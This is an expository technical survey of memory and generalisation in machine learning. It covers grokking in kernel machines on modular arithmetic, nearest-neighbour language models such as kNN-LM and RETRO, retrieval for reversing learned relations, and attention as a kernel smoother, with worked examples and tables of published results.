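Modular arithmetic is a harder test of whether a kernel machine can abstract, because similar inputs have different answers. In addition modulo 61, sums wrap around like hours on a clock, so 40 + 30 gives 9. There are 61² = 3,721 possible pairs. *Emergence in non-neural models* (Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2024) encodes each number as 61 entries, all 0 except a single 1, and joins the two codes into an input of 122 entries. The codes don't reflect numerical order, so 5 is no closer to 6 than to 50.

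With ordinary distance, the nearest neighbors of a new pair (a, b) are stored pairs that share one of its numbers in the same position. All of them have the wrong answer for (a, b), because changing only one number always changes the sum. A one-nearest-neighbor predictor is therefore always wrong when such a pair is stored, while random guessing would be right one time in 61.

Neural networks trained on such tasks often show grokking. They fit the training data early, give wrong answers on nearly all new pairs for a long time, and then improve rapidly to near-perfect accuracy. Mallinar and colleagues found the same pattern in recursive feature machines. Training loss was zero in every round because the kernel regression fitted all the training pairs exactly. For about the first eight rounds, accuracy on new pairs stayed near zero and the test loss barely moved. Accuracy then climbed sharply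 to 100 percent. Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin (2026) replicated this result in *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* and found that training on a random half of the pairs was enough to reach 100 percent accuracy.

#### The learned matrix

M changed steadily during the rounds when the test results did not change. At the end, the blocks of M that link the first number to the second had a striped pattern called circulant, in which each row repeats the row above it, shifted by one place. In some cases the stripes ran the other way. Multiplication seemed to produce no pattern until Mallinar and colleagues reordered the numbers. Every nonzero number modulo 61 is a power of 2, and multiplying two such numbers adds their exponents. Sorting the rows and columns by exponent revealed the same stripes.

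To test whether the stripes were enough, they filled a circulant block with random values and used it to transform the inputs. An ordinary Gaussian kernel machine solved addition and multiplication on these transformed inputs without learning features, and did better than the recursive feature machine. The fixed kernel had failed on the original inputs only because it measured the wrong kind of similarity.

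Circulant matrices suit this task because they are tied to the Fourier transform, which represents a number a by waves e^(−2πika/p), with p = 61 and one wave for each frequency k. Multiplying the waves for a and b gives the wave for a + b, with the wrap-around handled automatically. Earlier studies found that neural networks use this method. Mallinar and colleagues proved that a quadratic kernel machine with suitable circulant matrices computes exactly the same function. In the proof for subtraction, the sum over stored pairs simplifies to a product of the two encoded numbers and a fixed matrix, which contains no training examples. But the proof assumes that training includes every pair and uses a separate matrix for each answer, so it does not explain how the machine generalizes from half the pairs.

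#### The same features in neural networks

Mallinar and colleagues also trained networks with one hidden layer on half of the pairs. These networks grokked all four operations and developed the same stripes. The correlation between WᵀW and the square root of the AGOP was 0.955 for addition, 0.942 for subtraction, 0.924 for multiplication and 0.929 for division. When trained on only 17.5 percent of the pairs, networks that received inputs transformed by a random circulant matrix reached 100 percent test accuracy within several hundred passes through the data. Networks with ordinary inputs had not reached that accuracy after 3,000 passes.

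These results count against explanations of grokking that depend on gradient descent or on the size of a network's weights, since the kernel machine has neither. They also count against the idea that grokking always marks a switch from lazy training to feature learning, because the kernel machine's features improved from the start. Kernel machines and neural networks are not interchangeable, though, and *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) proposes a modified recursive feature machine to close a gap between them on mathematical tasks with corrupted data.

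### When the machine learns a smaller rule

Tomàs and colleagues found that the choice of training pairs can stop the machine from learning addition. They held out the 61 doubles modulo 61, such as 7 + 7, and trained it on the other 3,660 pairs. It got all the doubles wrong. When they removed one more random pair from training, accuracy on the held-out pairs rose to 98 percent with a Gaussian kernel. A quadratic kernel needed more removals and reached 91 percent after 200.

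The reason is the symmetry of the training set. Without the doubles, the set contains the mirror image (b, a) of every training pair (a, b). The learned matrix encoded only this swap, and a double is its own mirror image. Removing one random pair leaves its partner unmatched, which breaks the symmetry.

To check this explanation, Tomàs and colleagues started the machine with the swap matrix and trained it on a random half of the pairs modulo 29. They predicted that it would answer a new pair correctly only if its mirror image was in the training set, and this held for every pair. The machine had the rule that order does not matter, but could use it only to look up stored answers. Starting from the identity matrix, the same algorithm learns enough from a random half of the pairs to answer all the others.

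Other models trained on this kind of data also closely reflect individual examples. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues, 2026) compared models with sets of templates, one for each training input. In a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) that learned modular addition, a measure of the model's resemblance to its templates rose along with its accuracy on new pairs of numbers, so a model can be organized around its training examples and still generalize beyond them.

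A kernel machine can therefore do more than memorize, even when it stores every training example and fits it exactly. In modular addition, the recursive feature machine stored and exactly fit every training pair both when it got every new pair wrong and when it got every new pair right. The two cases differed in the learned matrix, which determined which stored pairs counted as similar.

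## How nearest-neighbor language models work

A nearest-neighbor language model takes its measure of similarity from an ordinary language model that has finished training, whereas a recursive feature machine learns its own. *Generalization through Memorization* (Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known version, kNN-LM. It searches stored text at every prediction and leaves the model's weights unchanged, so researchers can measure what this explicit memory adds to parametric memory, the information about the training text that the weights already hold.

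### The algorithm

A language model reads the text so far, called the context, and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Along the way, it turns the context into a vector. Khandelwal and colleagues used a transformer with 16 layers and 247 million weights. Each layer has an attention step, which gathers information from earlier tokens, and then a feedforward network, which processes the result. They took the context vector, a list of 1,024 numbers, from the last layer, after the attention step and before the feedforward network.

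The method has five steps:

1. **Build the datastore.** Run the model once over a body of text. For every token in it, store the vector of the preceding context together with the token itself.
2. **Encode the query.** Run the model on the new context to get its vector and the model's own probabilities, p_LM.
3. **Search.** Find the k stored vectors closest to the query vector.
4. **Turn distances into weights.** A neighbor at squared distance dᵢ gets the weight exp(−dᵢ). The probability p_kNN of a token is the total weight of the neighbors that vote for it, divided by the weight of all k neighbors.
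5. **Mix.** Combine the two sets of probabilities, using a fixed mixing weight λ:

p(y) = λ · p_kNN(y) + (1 − λ) · p_LM(y)

Suppose the search returns three neighbors at squared distances 1, 2 and 2, and the tokens stored with them are Paris, Paris and Lyon. Their weights are 0.368, 0.135 and 0.135. Paris gets (0.368 + 0.135) / 0.638 = 0.788, and Lyon gets the remaining 0.212. If the base model gives Paris a probability of 0.40 and λ is 0.25, the final probability is 0.25 × 0.788 + 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.497.

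Steps 3 and 4 form a Gaussian kernel smoother restricted to the k nearest examples. Like any smoother, it can only blend stored answers, so a token that isn't stored with any of the neighbors gets a probability of zero. Mixing in the base model's predictions gives such tokens a nonzero probability.

The main datastore came from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with 103 million training tokens, and had one entry per token. To search it quickly, Khandelwal and colleagues used FAISS, a software library that finds approximate nearest neighbors. FAISS grouped the stored vectors into 4,096 clusters, searched only the 32 clusters closest to each query, and returned 1,024 neighbors.

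### The original results

Perplexity is the inverse of the probability that a model gives the correct next token, averaged geometrically over a text. If Paris is correct in the example above, that token's contribution falls from 1/0.40 = 2.5 to 1/0.497 = 2.01.

| Training text | Datastore | Test text | Perplexity without datastore | Perplexity with datastore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | Same text | Wikipedia | 18.65 | 16.12 |
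| Books | Same text | Books | 11.89 | 10.89 |
| Wikipedia, 100 million tokens | Wikipedia, 3 billion tokens | Wikipedia | 19.59 | 13.73 |
| Wikipedia, 3 billion tokens | Books | Books | 34.84 | 20.47 |

The first two rows are the most surprising because the datastore held only text the model had already trained on. In the third row, searching 3 billion tokens worked better than training on them, since a model of the same design trained on all 3 billion reached only 15.17 without a datastore.

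The models in that comparison have the same number of weights but use different amounts of memory. Even compressed to 64 bytes each, the stored vectors for 3 billion tokens take up more than 180 gigabytes, while 247 million weights take up about one gigabyte. A larger network might have learned more from the same text.

The benefit of adding a datastore shrinks as the base model improves. Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023), in *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, added datastores to models from the GPT-2 family and found that perplexity fell by 3.41 points for a model with 82 million parameters but by 0.80 for one with 774 million. Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, found that the method still lowered the perplexity of newer models on Wikipedia text, though it generally hurt their reasoning. A datastore that included WikiText-103 lowered perplexity from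 10.63 to 9.74 for Llama-2-7B and from 9.70 to 9.32 for Llama-3-8B. A datastore of mathematics textbooks raised both models' perplexity on the same test.

### Where the average gain comes from

Using the datastore makes most predictions slightly worse. *kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* (2023) reports that on WikiText-103 it improved the prediction for only 42 percent of tokens. Average perplexity still fell because some of those predictions improved greatly.

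When the neighbors' prediction has a weight of λ = 0.25, the correct token keeps at least three quarters of its base probability, which limits the loss on any one token but not the gain. For example, one of Khandelwal and colleagues' test passages describes how people gather on Anzac Day to "honour" the dead of the Gallipoli campaign. The base model gave "honour" a probability of 0.025, and the neighbors gave it 0.995. The mixed probability is 0.27, more than ten times the base probability. In the perplexity average, that gain outweighs the losses on eight tokens where the neighbors give the correct token zero probability.

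The neighbors did so well here because a training article contained nearly the same passage. Khandelwal and colleagues found that the method helped most with facts, names and near-duplicate sentences, and concluded that it suits rare patterns. But *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (Nishida, Morishita and colleagues, 2025) found that the method mainly helps predict common tokens.

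### Is the datastore only a better memory?

Khandelwal and colleagues tested whether the datastore helps because it supplies what the network failed to memorize from its training text. They trained the same network without dropout, a technique that discourages memorization by randomly switching off units during training. The new network eventually predicted every training token perfectly, but its perplexity on unseen validation text was 28.59, compared with 17.96 for the original.

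They then mixed the memorizing network with the original, as they had done with the datastore. This improved perplexity by only 0.1, compared with 1.9 for the datastore. Both memories held the whole training text, so the difference must come from how they apply it to new contexts. Xu and colleagues got a similar result by training their own base model further until it fitted the training text almost perfectly. Mixing this model with the original lowered perplexity only from 21.75 to 21.73.

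Matching words does not work as well as comparing vectors. An n-gram model matches words by counting which tokens followed the last few words of the context in its training text. Mixing one with the transformer improved perplexity by only 0.2. One test passage, about an early New Zealand rugby team, shows what vectors can add. It ends with "impact on the". Several training passages contain those three words, followed by "district", "game" or "development". The vector search put almost all its weight on a training passage about the same team, where the next word was "development", the correct answer.

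Later work makes the n-gram result look less decisive. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) finds the longest ending of the context that also occurs in a collection of text, then counts which tokens followed it. With a collection of 360 billion tokens, it lowered the perplexity of GPT-J, a network trained on the same collection, from 6.51 to 5.85. With 1.8 trillion tokens, it lowered the perplexity of the much larger Llama-2 70B from 4.65 to 3.95. Exact matching can therefore add a good deal to what a network's weights hold if the collection is large enough to contain long matches.

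Long matches also explain much of the original gain. In *You can't pick your neighbors, or can you?*, Drozdov, Wang and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the datastore without passages that shared eight or more consecutive words with the test text.

| Test text | No datastore | Full datastore | Datastore without long matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | 18.65 | 16.12 | 18.05 |
| Books | 50.95 | 43.93 | 44.97 |

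Only about a quarter of the gain survived on WikiText-103, which contains a lot of duplicated text, compared with about 85 percent on books. Some useful neighbors in the books shared only a general meaning with the query. For example, one neighbor of a sentence by Thoreau about floating down a "historic stream" came from a passage about boats going up a "majestic stream". So the gain on WikiText-103 came mostly from near-copying, but the method can also generalize from looser resemblance.

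### Similarity may be easier to learn than prediction

Khandelwal and colleagues explain the gain by dividing a language model's job into representing the context and predicting the next token from that representation. Anyone who knows English can tell that "Dickens wrote" and "Dickens is the author of" should have the same continuations, even without knowing any of his books. A model that represents the two contexts alike can look up the continuation of one and use it for the other.

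One explanation for why a datastore helps is that networks are better at representing a context than at predicting the next word from that representation. They have enough capacity to memorize every training example, but doing so damages the representations that let them generalize. A datastore avoids this problem by storing the examples outside the network.

Results with different context vectors fit this explanation. Using the input to the last feedforward network as the context vector lowered validation perplexity from 17.96 to 16.06, while using the model's output lowered it only to 17.07. Khandelwal and colleagues suggest that the last feedforward network contributes more to prediction, and attention more to representing the context.

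However, the network in the memorization control stored the training text in its weights and also had different context vectors. The control therefore doesn't test whether a small trained component could replace the datastore if the original context vectors stayed fixed.

### How much of the gain needs retrieval?

Xu and colleagues ran that test. They started from a similarity between the datastore and a language model's ordinary output layer. The output layer holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. It takes the dot product of each of these with the context vector, then converts the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. The datastore does nearly the same thing, as expanding the squared distance between a query q and a stored vector kᵢ shows:

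‖q − kᵢ‖² = ‖q‖² − 2q·kᵢ + ‖kᵢ‖²

The term ‖q‖² is the same for every neighbor, so it cancels when the weights are divided by their sum, leaving a dot product and a constant for each stored vector. A datastore is therefore like an output layer with many vectors per token. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the datastore had about 150 million vectors for a vocabulary of 33,000, or roughly 4,500 per token.

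They replaced this datastore with a trained matrix that had just one vector per token, and kept the rest of the network fixed. Like the datastore, the matrix used the vector from just before the last feedforward network (here called the attention vector). The ordinary output layer uses the vector that comes out of that network (the output vector).

| Mixed with the base model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
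| Nothing | 21.75 |
| Datastore of output vectors | 20.73 |
| New matrix, using the output vector | 20.69 |
| New matrix, using the attention vector | 20.35 |
| Datastore of attention vectors, exact search | 19.74 |
| Datastore of attention vectors, approximate search | 19.17 |
| Second network, trained from a different random start | 18.94 |

The new matrix on the attention vector recovered about 55 percent of the datastore's gain without retrieving anything. Xu and colleagues credit this to combining two views of the same context, but the second view seems to play a smaller role, because about three quarters of the matrix's improvement also appeared when it used the ordinary output vector. Much of the benefit seems to come from training another output matrix after the rest of the network is fixed, and then averaging the two predictions.

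The choice of vector mattered much more for the datastore itself. Storing every training example worked no better than training one new vector per token when the datastore used output vectors, but it worked better by more than a point with attention vectors. This supports Khandelwal and colleagues' view that the attention vectors contain a useful measure of similarity that the output layer does not fully use.

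The last row of the table is a reason not to read too much into any perplexity gain. Averaging the base model with a second network of the same design lowered perplexity slightly more than adding the datastore did. But a mixture of three networks and a datastore did better than a mixture of four networks, so the two benefits are at least partly separate.

#### Approximate search and temperature

Xu and colleagues also attribute part of the datastore's gain to the approximate search in FAISS, because exact search raised perplexity from 19.17 to 19.74. They suggest that exact search follows the training text too closely and that small search errors counteract this. But exact search kept more than three quarters of the gain, so the errors can explain only a small part of it.

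The third factor is temperature, a number τ that divides the distances before step 4 turns them into weights. In the example with Paris and Lyon, raising τ from 1 to 2 lowers the neighbors' probability for Paris from 0.788 to 0.726, and lowering τ to 0.5 raises the probability to 0.893. The original formula has no temperature, which is equivalent to τ = 1. That was close to the best value for the original experiments, but in some of Xu and colleagues' settings, a better choice lowered perplexity by up to 3.7 percent. Later versions of the formula often include τ. *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap* (2026), which applies the method to syntax, uses one of these versions.

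Temperature also helps explain why the two papers got conflicting results. Replacing FAISS's approximate distances with exact ones improved results for Khandelwal and colleagues but at first worsened them for Xu and colleagues. Once Xu and colleagues tuned the temperature for the full datastore, exact distances gave better results for them too, although approximate neighbors still worked slightly better than exact ones.

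#### The part that remains unexplained

Replacing the datastore with a trained matrix still lost almost half of the gain, and adding more trained vectors did not recover it. With nine vectors per token instead of one, the matrix applied to the attention vector did slightly worse, while the datastore kept improving as it grew.

An output layer that receives only 1,024 numbers can't produce every possible set of probabilities over a large vocabulary. Xu and colleagues suspected that a datastore might get around this limit, called the softmax bottleneck. In *On Retrieval Augmentation and the Limitations of Language Model Training*, Chiang, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested the idea on a model whose perplexity fell from 20.13 to 16.92 with a datastore. For each context, they searched for an input that would make the model's own output layer reproduce the kNN-LM's probabilities. The inputs they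 found gave a perplexity of 16.76, so the output layer can express the better predictions, but the earlier layers don't produce the inputs it would need.

Chiang and colleagues propose that irrelevant detail in the training text is part of the cause. They invented 500 villagers and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on sentences that named a villager, added an unrelated description and then named the villager's child. When tested on sentences without the description, the model gave the correct children's names much lower probabilities than it would have if it had fully learned the facts. GPT-3.5 Turbo also failed a version of this test, so using a larger model may not solve the problem.

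A datastore lowered GPT-2 XL's perplexity on the villager dataset from 19.66 to 17.69, but a small network trained on the same stored vectors and tokens lowered it to 10.76. On WikiText-103, the small network achieved only a little under half of the datastore's improvement. Chiang and colleagues write that the reason for the datastore's benefit "remains not fully clear".

### Implications for parametric memory

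If Khandelwal and colleagues are right, the main weakness of parametric memory is interference. The weights can store the training text, but memorizing it exactly makes the model worse at recognizing similar contexts. Explicit memory would then have a lasting advantage, because adding an example to a datastore does not change the model's representation of contexts.

Xu and colleagues' results suggest that the network already contains some of the missing information, and that better output layers or training could extract it without a datastore. Chiang and colleagues attribute the problem to the link between a fact and the wording around it. Both explanations could be true, and the experiments do not establish how much each contributes.

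More recent work suggests that parametric memory still misses useful information at larger scales. In *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) trained models and then let them retrieve documents from the same training data, adding the documents to the prompt instead of mixing probabilities. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many academic subjects, retrieval helped as much as multiplying the training compute by about 4.9 on average, but only by 2.9 for the largest model. Some of this benefit may come from the separately trained models that found and ranked the documents, or from the extra computation the main model used to read them.

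A language model can also use a document in its prompt in ways that a kNN-LM cannot use its datastore. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) argues that weights mainly keep what the training task made explicit. A model trained on "Plato taught Aristotle" may be unable to say who taught Aristotle, although it can answer easily when that sentence is in the prompt. The paper's models did better on many problems of this kind when they were given the relevant training examples directly. A kNN-LM's datastore would not help in the same way, because it stores the sentence only as contexts paired with next tokens. It has an entry in which "Aristotle" follows "Plato taught", but none from that sentence in which "Plato" follows a question about Aristotle.

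## Where explicit memory helps and where it fails

Adding a datastore to a trained model is also a way to find out what its weights lack. If the datastore improves a certain kind of prediction, the weights held the relevant information poorly or in a form the model could not use. If it doesn't help, the result is harder to interpret, because the weights may already be good enough or the search may have returned the wrong examples.

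### Predicting rare words

Khandelwal and colleagues concluded, mainly from individual examples, that explicit memory suits rare patterns. Nishida and colleagues tested this on rare tokens by combining GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion weights) with a datastore of 117 million tokens from WikiText-103. The datastore lowered perplexity from 14.37 to 10.74 on the usual test text, but only from 17.30 to 15.68 on a new test text that they chose for its many rare words.

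The final probability is a weighted average, so the datastore improves a prediction only if the neighbors give the correct token a higher probability than the base model does. On average, the neighbors did so only for tokens that occur roughly 100,000 times or more in the datastore. For tokens that occur fewer than 1,000 times, they did much worse than the base model. The table gives average probabilities for four tokens, with a mixing weight of 0.25.

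| Correct token | Occurrences in datastore | Base model | Neighbors | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| intoxicated | 5 | 0.518 | 0.137 | 0.423 |
| FreeBSD | 6 | 0.320 | 0.029 | 0.247 |
| recommendation | 966 | 0.309 | 0.016 | 0.236 |
| song | 67,141 | 0.421 | 0.525 | 0.447 |

The search is the main problem. Even when 1,024 neighbors were retrieved, a token stored fewer than ten times was usually not among them, so its neighbor-based probability was zero. The stored contexts of a rare token are also scattered among those of other tokens. For one passage that should continue with "FreeBSD", the three closest stored contexts were followed by "the", "Perl" and "a". Retrieving more neighbors finds the rare token more often but also brings in more wrong tokens, and no setting that Nishida and colleagues tried solved the problem.

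This result does not fully contradict the original claim, because a rare passage can end in a common word. Nishida and colleagues also found no special benefit in rare contexts, but they measured rarity by how often the last one to five tokens occurred in the datastore, which can't identify a passage that is rare as a whole. GPT-2's training text also excluded Wikipedia, so the datastore held text that was new to the model. The experiment therefore does not show how well a model's weights retain rare words from its training text.

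### Grammar with rare words

In *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap*, published in August 2026, Liu and Kim report what looks like the opposite result. They gave models pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and counted how often a model gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. They then grouped the pairs by how common their content words were. These are the results for GPT-2 XL with 16 neighbors:

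| Construction | Content words | Without datastore | With datastore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | Common | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Subject-verb agreement | Rare | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Questions with "who", "what" and similar words | Common | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Questions with "who", "what" and similar words | Rare | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Relative clauses | Common | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Relative clauses | Rare | 0.41 | 0.70 |

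Without a datastore, GPT-2 XL did worse than chance (0.5) when a relative clause contained rare words. A fully abstract rule for relative clauses would work with any nouns, so the grammar in GPT-2 XL's weights is evidently tied in part to familiar words. A much smaller model, trained on 50 million words of the kind young children hear, showed a similar pattern. The datastore narrowed the performance gap between common and rare words in every test but never closed it.

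The stored sentences served as examples of a grammatical pattern, and their topics mattered little. When Liu and Kim searched with vectors that represented only word meanings, retrieval mostly left accuracy unchanged or lowered it. For items with rare words, random sentences that contained the construction being tested helped at least as much as the most similar sentences without it.

The two studies are compatible if rare words play different roles in them. In the test by Nishida and colleagues, the rare token is the answer, so the datastore can support it only if the search retrieves an entry with exactly that token. In a grammar test, the answer may be a common word with rare words around it. For example, a sentence that begins "The falconers that the abbot admires" should continue with "are", not "is", and any stored sentence with a plural subject in the same position supports "are".

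Neither study tested this explanation. Liu and Kim averaged the frequency of all the content words in a sentence, and in some of their pairs the word that differs is a noun. Scoring only the word that differs, and grouping the pairs by its frequency, would settle whether the explanation is right. The number of neighbors may also matter. For rare words, 16 neighbors always worked better than 1,024, the number Nishida and colleagues used in most of their analysis. But at every number they tried, the neighbors gave rare tokens less probability than the base model did, so the number of neighbors can't be the whole explanation.

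### Questions that require reasoning

In 2024, Geng and colleagues tested whether kNN-LM's lower perplexity leads to better answers. They built one datastore of general text and one of mathematics textbooks, and added each to three models with seven or eight billion weights. On nine classification tests, such as judging whether a review is positive, a datastore often helped, but the gains were small and uneven. Some were also accidental, as when the textbook datastore corrected a model's judgment of a review because the retrieved passages, though unrelated to the review, happened to contain positive words.

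The datastores mostly lowered performance on tasks that require combining several pieces of information. Llama-2-7B solved 14.8 percent of a set of mathematical word problems on its own, 12.1 percent with the general datastore, and 13.5 percent with the textbook datastore.

Two errors show why. A model asked to name the largest supermarket chain in the UK correctly answered Tesco without a datastore. With one, it answered Asda, because a stored passage had that name after the words "Supermarket giant". A model asked to count three violins, three trombones, a flute and four trumpets correctly answered 11 on its own but 10 with the datastore, where the neighbors were contexts that called for some number. In both cases, the neighbors fit the grammar of the sentence but had no bearing on the question, so the sensitivity to structure that helped in the grammar tests was a handicap.

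Geng and colleagues then made sure the correct answer was always among the neighbors. Llama-3-8B's score rose from 55.8 to 95.6 percent on OpenbookQA, a multiple-choice science test. On two sets of open-ended questions, it rose from 23.6 to 46.4 percent and from 25.1 to 49.9 percent. Better search would therefore help a great deal, but even with perfect search, the model scored below 50 percent on both open-ended sets.

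The mixing formula may explain part of the remaining failure. Suppose the base model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.5 and the right answer 0.05. With a mixing weight of 0.3, the highest that Geng and colleagues considered, neighbors that all support the right answer raise its probability to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.335. The wrong answer is still more probable, at 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. A larger weight would fix this case but hurt more whenever the neighbors are wrong. When Geng and colleagues fitted the weight to examples from two of the question sets, using ordinary search, the best value was close to zero.

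A kNN-LM adds its neighbors' votes after the model has finished computing, so the model can't use the search results in its reasoning. Fang and colleagues later tested putting retrieved documents in the prompt instead, where they can affect every step of the answer. The table gives percent accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B. In majority voting, the model attempts each question several times and its most frequent answer is scored.

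| Method | MMLU (academic subjects) | MATH-500 (mathematics) | GPQA (science) | SimpleQA (short facts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 71.6 | 48.7 | 30.6 | 1.5 |
| Retrieved documents | 77.7 | 56.8 | 34.8 | 74.0 |
| Majority voting | 75.3 | 55.9 | 31.4 | – |
| Both | 81.0 | 64.3 | 36.1 | – |

Retrieval helped most with short facts, few of which the model could recall from its weights. It also helped with mathematics and science, and most of that benefit remained when the model could already make several attempts. The harm that Geng and colleagues found therefore comes from voting on the next word, not from retrieval in general.

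For the models that Fang and colleagues trained themselves, retrieval improved MMLU results as much as using about 6.2 times the training compute in science and mathematics subjects, but only 2.5 times in the humanities. One might expect the opposite if explicit memory only supplied missing facts. Leaked test questions explain some of the gain, since 32 percent of the MATH-500 questions appeared in the training data, but a substantial improvement remained after the researchers removed documents that overlapped with the questions. All these models are small by current standards, and the benefit shrank as training compute grew, so the strongest models may gain less.

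### RETRO and copying

A model can also learn during training to use retrieved text. *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) describes such a model, called RETRO. It divides text into chunks of 64 tokens. After each chunk, it retrieves similar chunks from a database, along with the 64 tokens that followed each one. A small second network encodes these passages, and the main network uses extra attention steps to draw on them as it predicts the next chunk. With a database of nearly two trillion tokens, RETRO performed about as well as GPT-3 on a broad collection of text, using one twenty-fifth as many weights.

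Some of this success came from copies of the test text. On WikiText-103, perplexity was 22.96 without retrieval, 18.97 with a database of Wikipedia text and 3.92 with the full database. Borgeaud and colleagues acknowledge that the last figure partly reflects overlap between the database and the test, so they also evaluated RETRO only on chunks that shared fewer than eight consecutive tokens with the closest stored text. RETRO still beat a similar model without retrieval, and they concluded that it both copies and generalizes from what it retrieves.

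Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues dispute this conclusion in *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers* (2023), because a chunk can pass the filter and still contain many short matches. They trained a smaller version of RETRO and examined its predictions token by token. Retrieval lowered the average loss by 11 percent, but almost all the improvement came from tokens that appeared in the retrieved passages. For the other tokens, improvements and setbacks nearly canceled out, leaving predictions slightly worse overall. When a token and the four before it matched a retrieved passage, the loss was 6 percent of its level for tokens with no match.

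The very low loss on longer matches is good evidence of copying, but the results for single matching words are harder to interpret. If a passage says "Plato taught Aristotle" and the model works out from it who taught Aristotle, its answer, "Plato", also appears in the passage, so this method would count it as overlap.

If copying drives the gain, RETRO should do better with a search for shared words than with one for similar meaning. Doostmohammadi, Norlund and colleagues (2023), in *Surface-Based Retrieval Reduces Perplexity of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, tested this by changing only the search method of a trained model. Perplexity was 14.00 without retrieval, 10.87 when the search compared sentence vectors, and 8.95 with BM25, a standard method that ranks passages by the words they share with the query.

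In kNN-LM, by contrast, comparing vectors worked better than matching words. This may be because kNN-LM's vectors come from a network trained to predict the next word, while RETRO's summarize a whole chunk and may lose the details that determine how the text continues.

RETRO's reliance on copying may also depend on how it learns to use retrieval. Doostmohammadi and Kuhlmann (2025), in *Studying the Role of Input-Neighbor Overlap in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Training Efficiency*, added RETRO's retrieval layers to an existing model with 345 million weights. During training, they limited how many tokens a retrieved passage could share with the 64-token chunk used as the query. The model barely learned to use retrieval until the limit rose above about 32 tokens, and beyond that point it learned faster with more overlap. The models that had not learned to use retrieval also answered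 fewer questions correctly when given relevant passages.

Doostmohammadi and Kuhlmann then replaced some of the retrieved text with paraphrases of the query chunk. Training reached its best perplexity with about 40 percent less data, and a model that had previously failed to use retrieval now used it successfully. The paraphrases also increased the number of shared words, so this experiment can't separate the effects of wording and meaning. It does suggest that a model first learns to use retrieved text from obvious matches.

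### Reversing a learned relation

Lampinen and colleagues study the difficulty of reversing facts such as "Plato taught Aristotle" as a problem of latent learning, which means learning something before it is useful. The term comes from experiments with rats in the first half of the 20th century. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water in a maze, but when they later became hungry or thirsty, they went straight to the right place.

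Lampinen and colleagues tested language models for this ability by training small transformers from scratch on invented facts about 1,000 entities. The training text stated 20,000 relations in one direction and all but 200 of them in reverse. The models could recall those 200 facts in the forward direction, and they could reverse a relation when the prompt stated its forward version. When the prompt did not include the forward version, they almost never produced the missing reversals.

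A second experiment used 4,096 codes, each replacing 40 symbols with others. For some codes, certain replacements appeared in the code's definition but never in an encoded message. The models could recite the definition and use it when it was in the prompt, but they failed to encode new messages that needed those replacements when the prompt didn't include it.

Lampinen and colleagues then put the relevant training document in the prompt, along with some irrelevant ones, during training and testing. The models now did well on the missing reversals and the unused parts of the codes. Irrelevant documents alone and larger training batches each helped little, so the improvement came from the information in the relevant document.

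In these experiments, explicit memory supports abstraction. The weights hold a general rule for reversing a relation, which the models learned from thousands of other facts and can apply to new names. They also hold the forward fact, but in a form that the model can't apply the rule to. Retrieval puts the fact into the prompt, where the model can apply the rule. Explicit memory replaces abstraction when a kNN-LM finds a near-copy of a passage and raises the probability of the word that followed it, because the model doesn't need to work out an answer that is already stored.

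Models have to learn to use memory in this way. In the main experiment, one training document in eight stated a relation and its reverse together, which gave the models practice at reversing facts within a single text. Without those documents, accuracy on the missing reversals was about 12 percent, even with the right document in the prompt, and about 6 percent in the corresponding test with codes.

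Models can also answer from their weights alone when related facts provide clues. On a set of more natural sentences about categories and their properties, models without retrieval handled reversals fairly well because similar things tended to have similar properties. When Lampinen and colleagues weakened these clues, accuracy fell with and without retrieval, and the advantage of retrieval became clearer but was still limited.

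The experiments also skip the hardest step, which is finding the relevant document among everything the model was trained on. The researchers chose the document themselves, but a real system would have to search for it. Adding reversed facts and other consequences to the training text would avoid the search, but it requires guessing in advance which questions will matter.

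## Lookup operations inside transformers

A datastore adds an external lookup to a transformer, but transformers also perform internal lookups that don't search the training set. Attention compares a token with the other tokens in the context and combines information from them. A feed-forward layer can be described as comparing its input with a fixed list of learned patterns.

### Attention as a kernel smoother

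An attention step multiplies each token's current vector by three learned matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v. The output for a token with query q is

output = Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ / √d) vⱼ / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ / √d)

where j runs over that token and the ones before it, and d is the number of entries in a query. This is a kernel smoother, with keys as the stored inputs and values as the stored answers. Tsai and colleagues restated attention in this form in *Transformer Dissection* (2019), and *A Coulomb Particle Model for Learning Kernel Attention in Transformers* (2026) traces the formula to work on regression by Nadaraya and Watson in 1964.

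In the context "blue car stopped", with d = 4, the query for "stopped" might have dot products of 0, 4 and 2 with the keys for "blue", "car" and "stopped". Dividing by √4 gives 0, 2 and 1. The exponentials are 1, 7.39 and 2.72, so the weights are 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24, and this step mostly fetches information about the car. If the three values were the single numbers 0, 10 and 4, the output would be about 7.6.

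If all the keys have the same length, attention is exactly a Gaussian smoother of width d^(1/4), because the dot product then differs from the squared distance only by terms that cancel. The similarity between tokens is not strictly a kernel, though, because queries and keys come from different matrices. "Stopped" can therefore match "car" strongly without the reverse being true.

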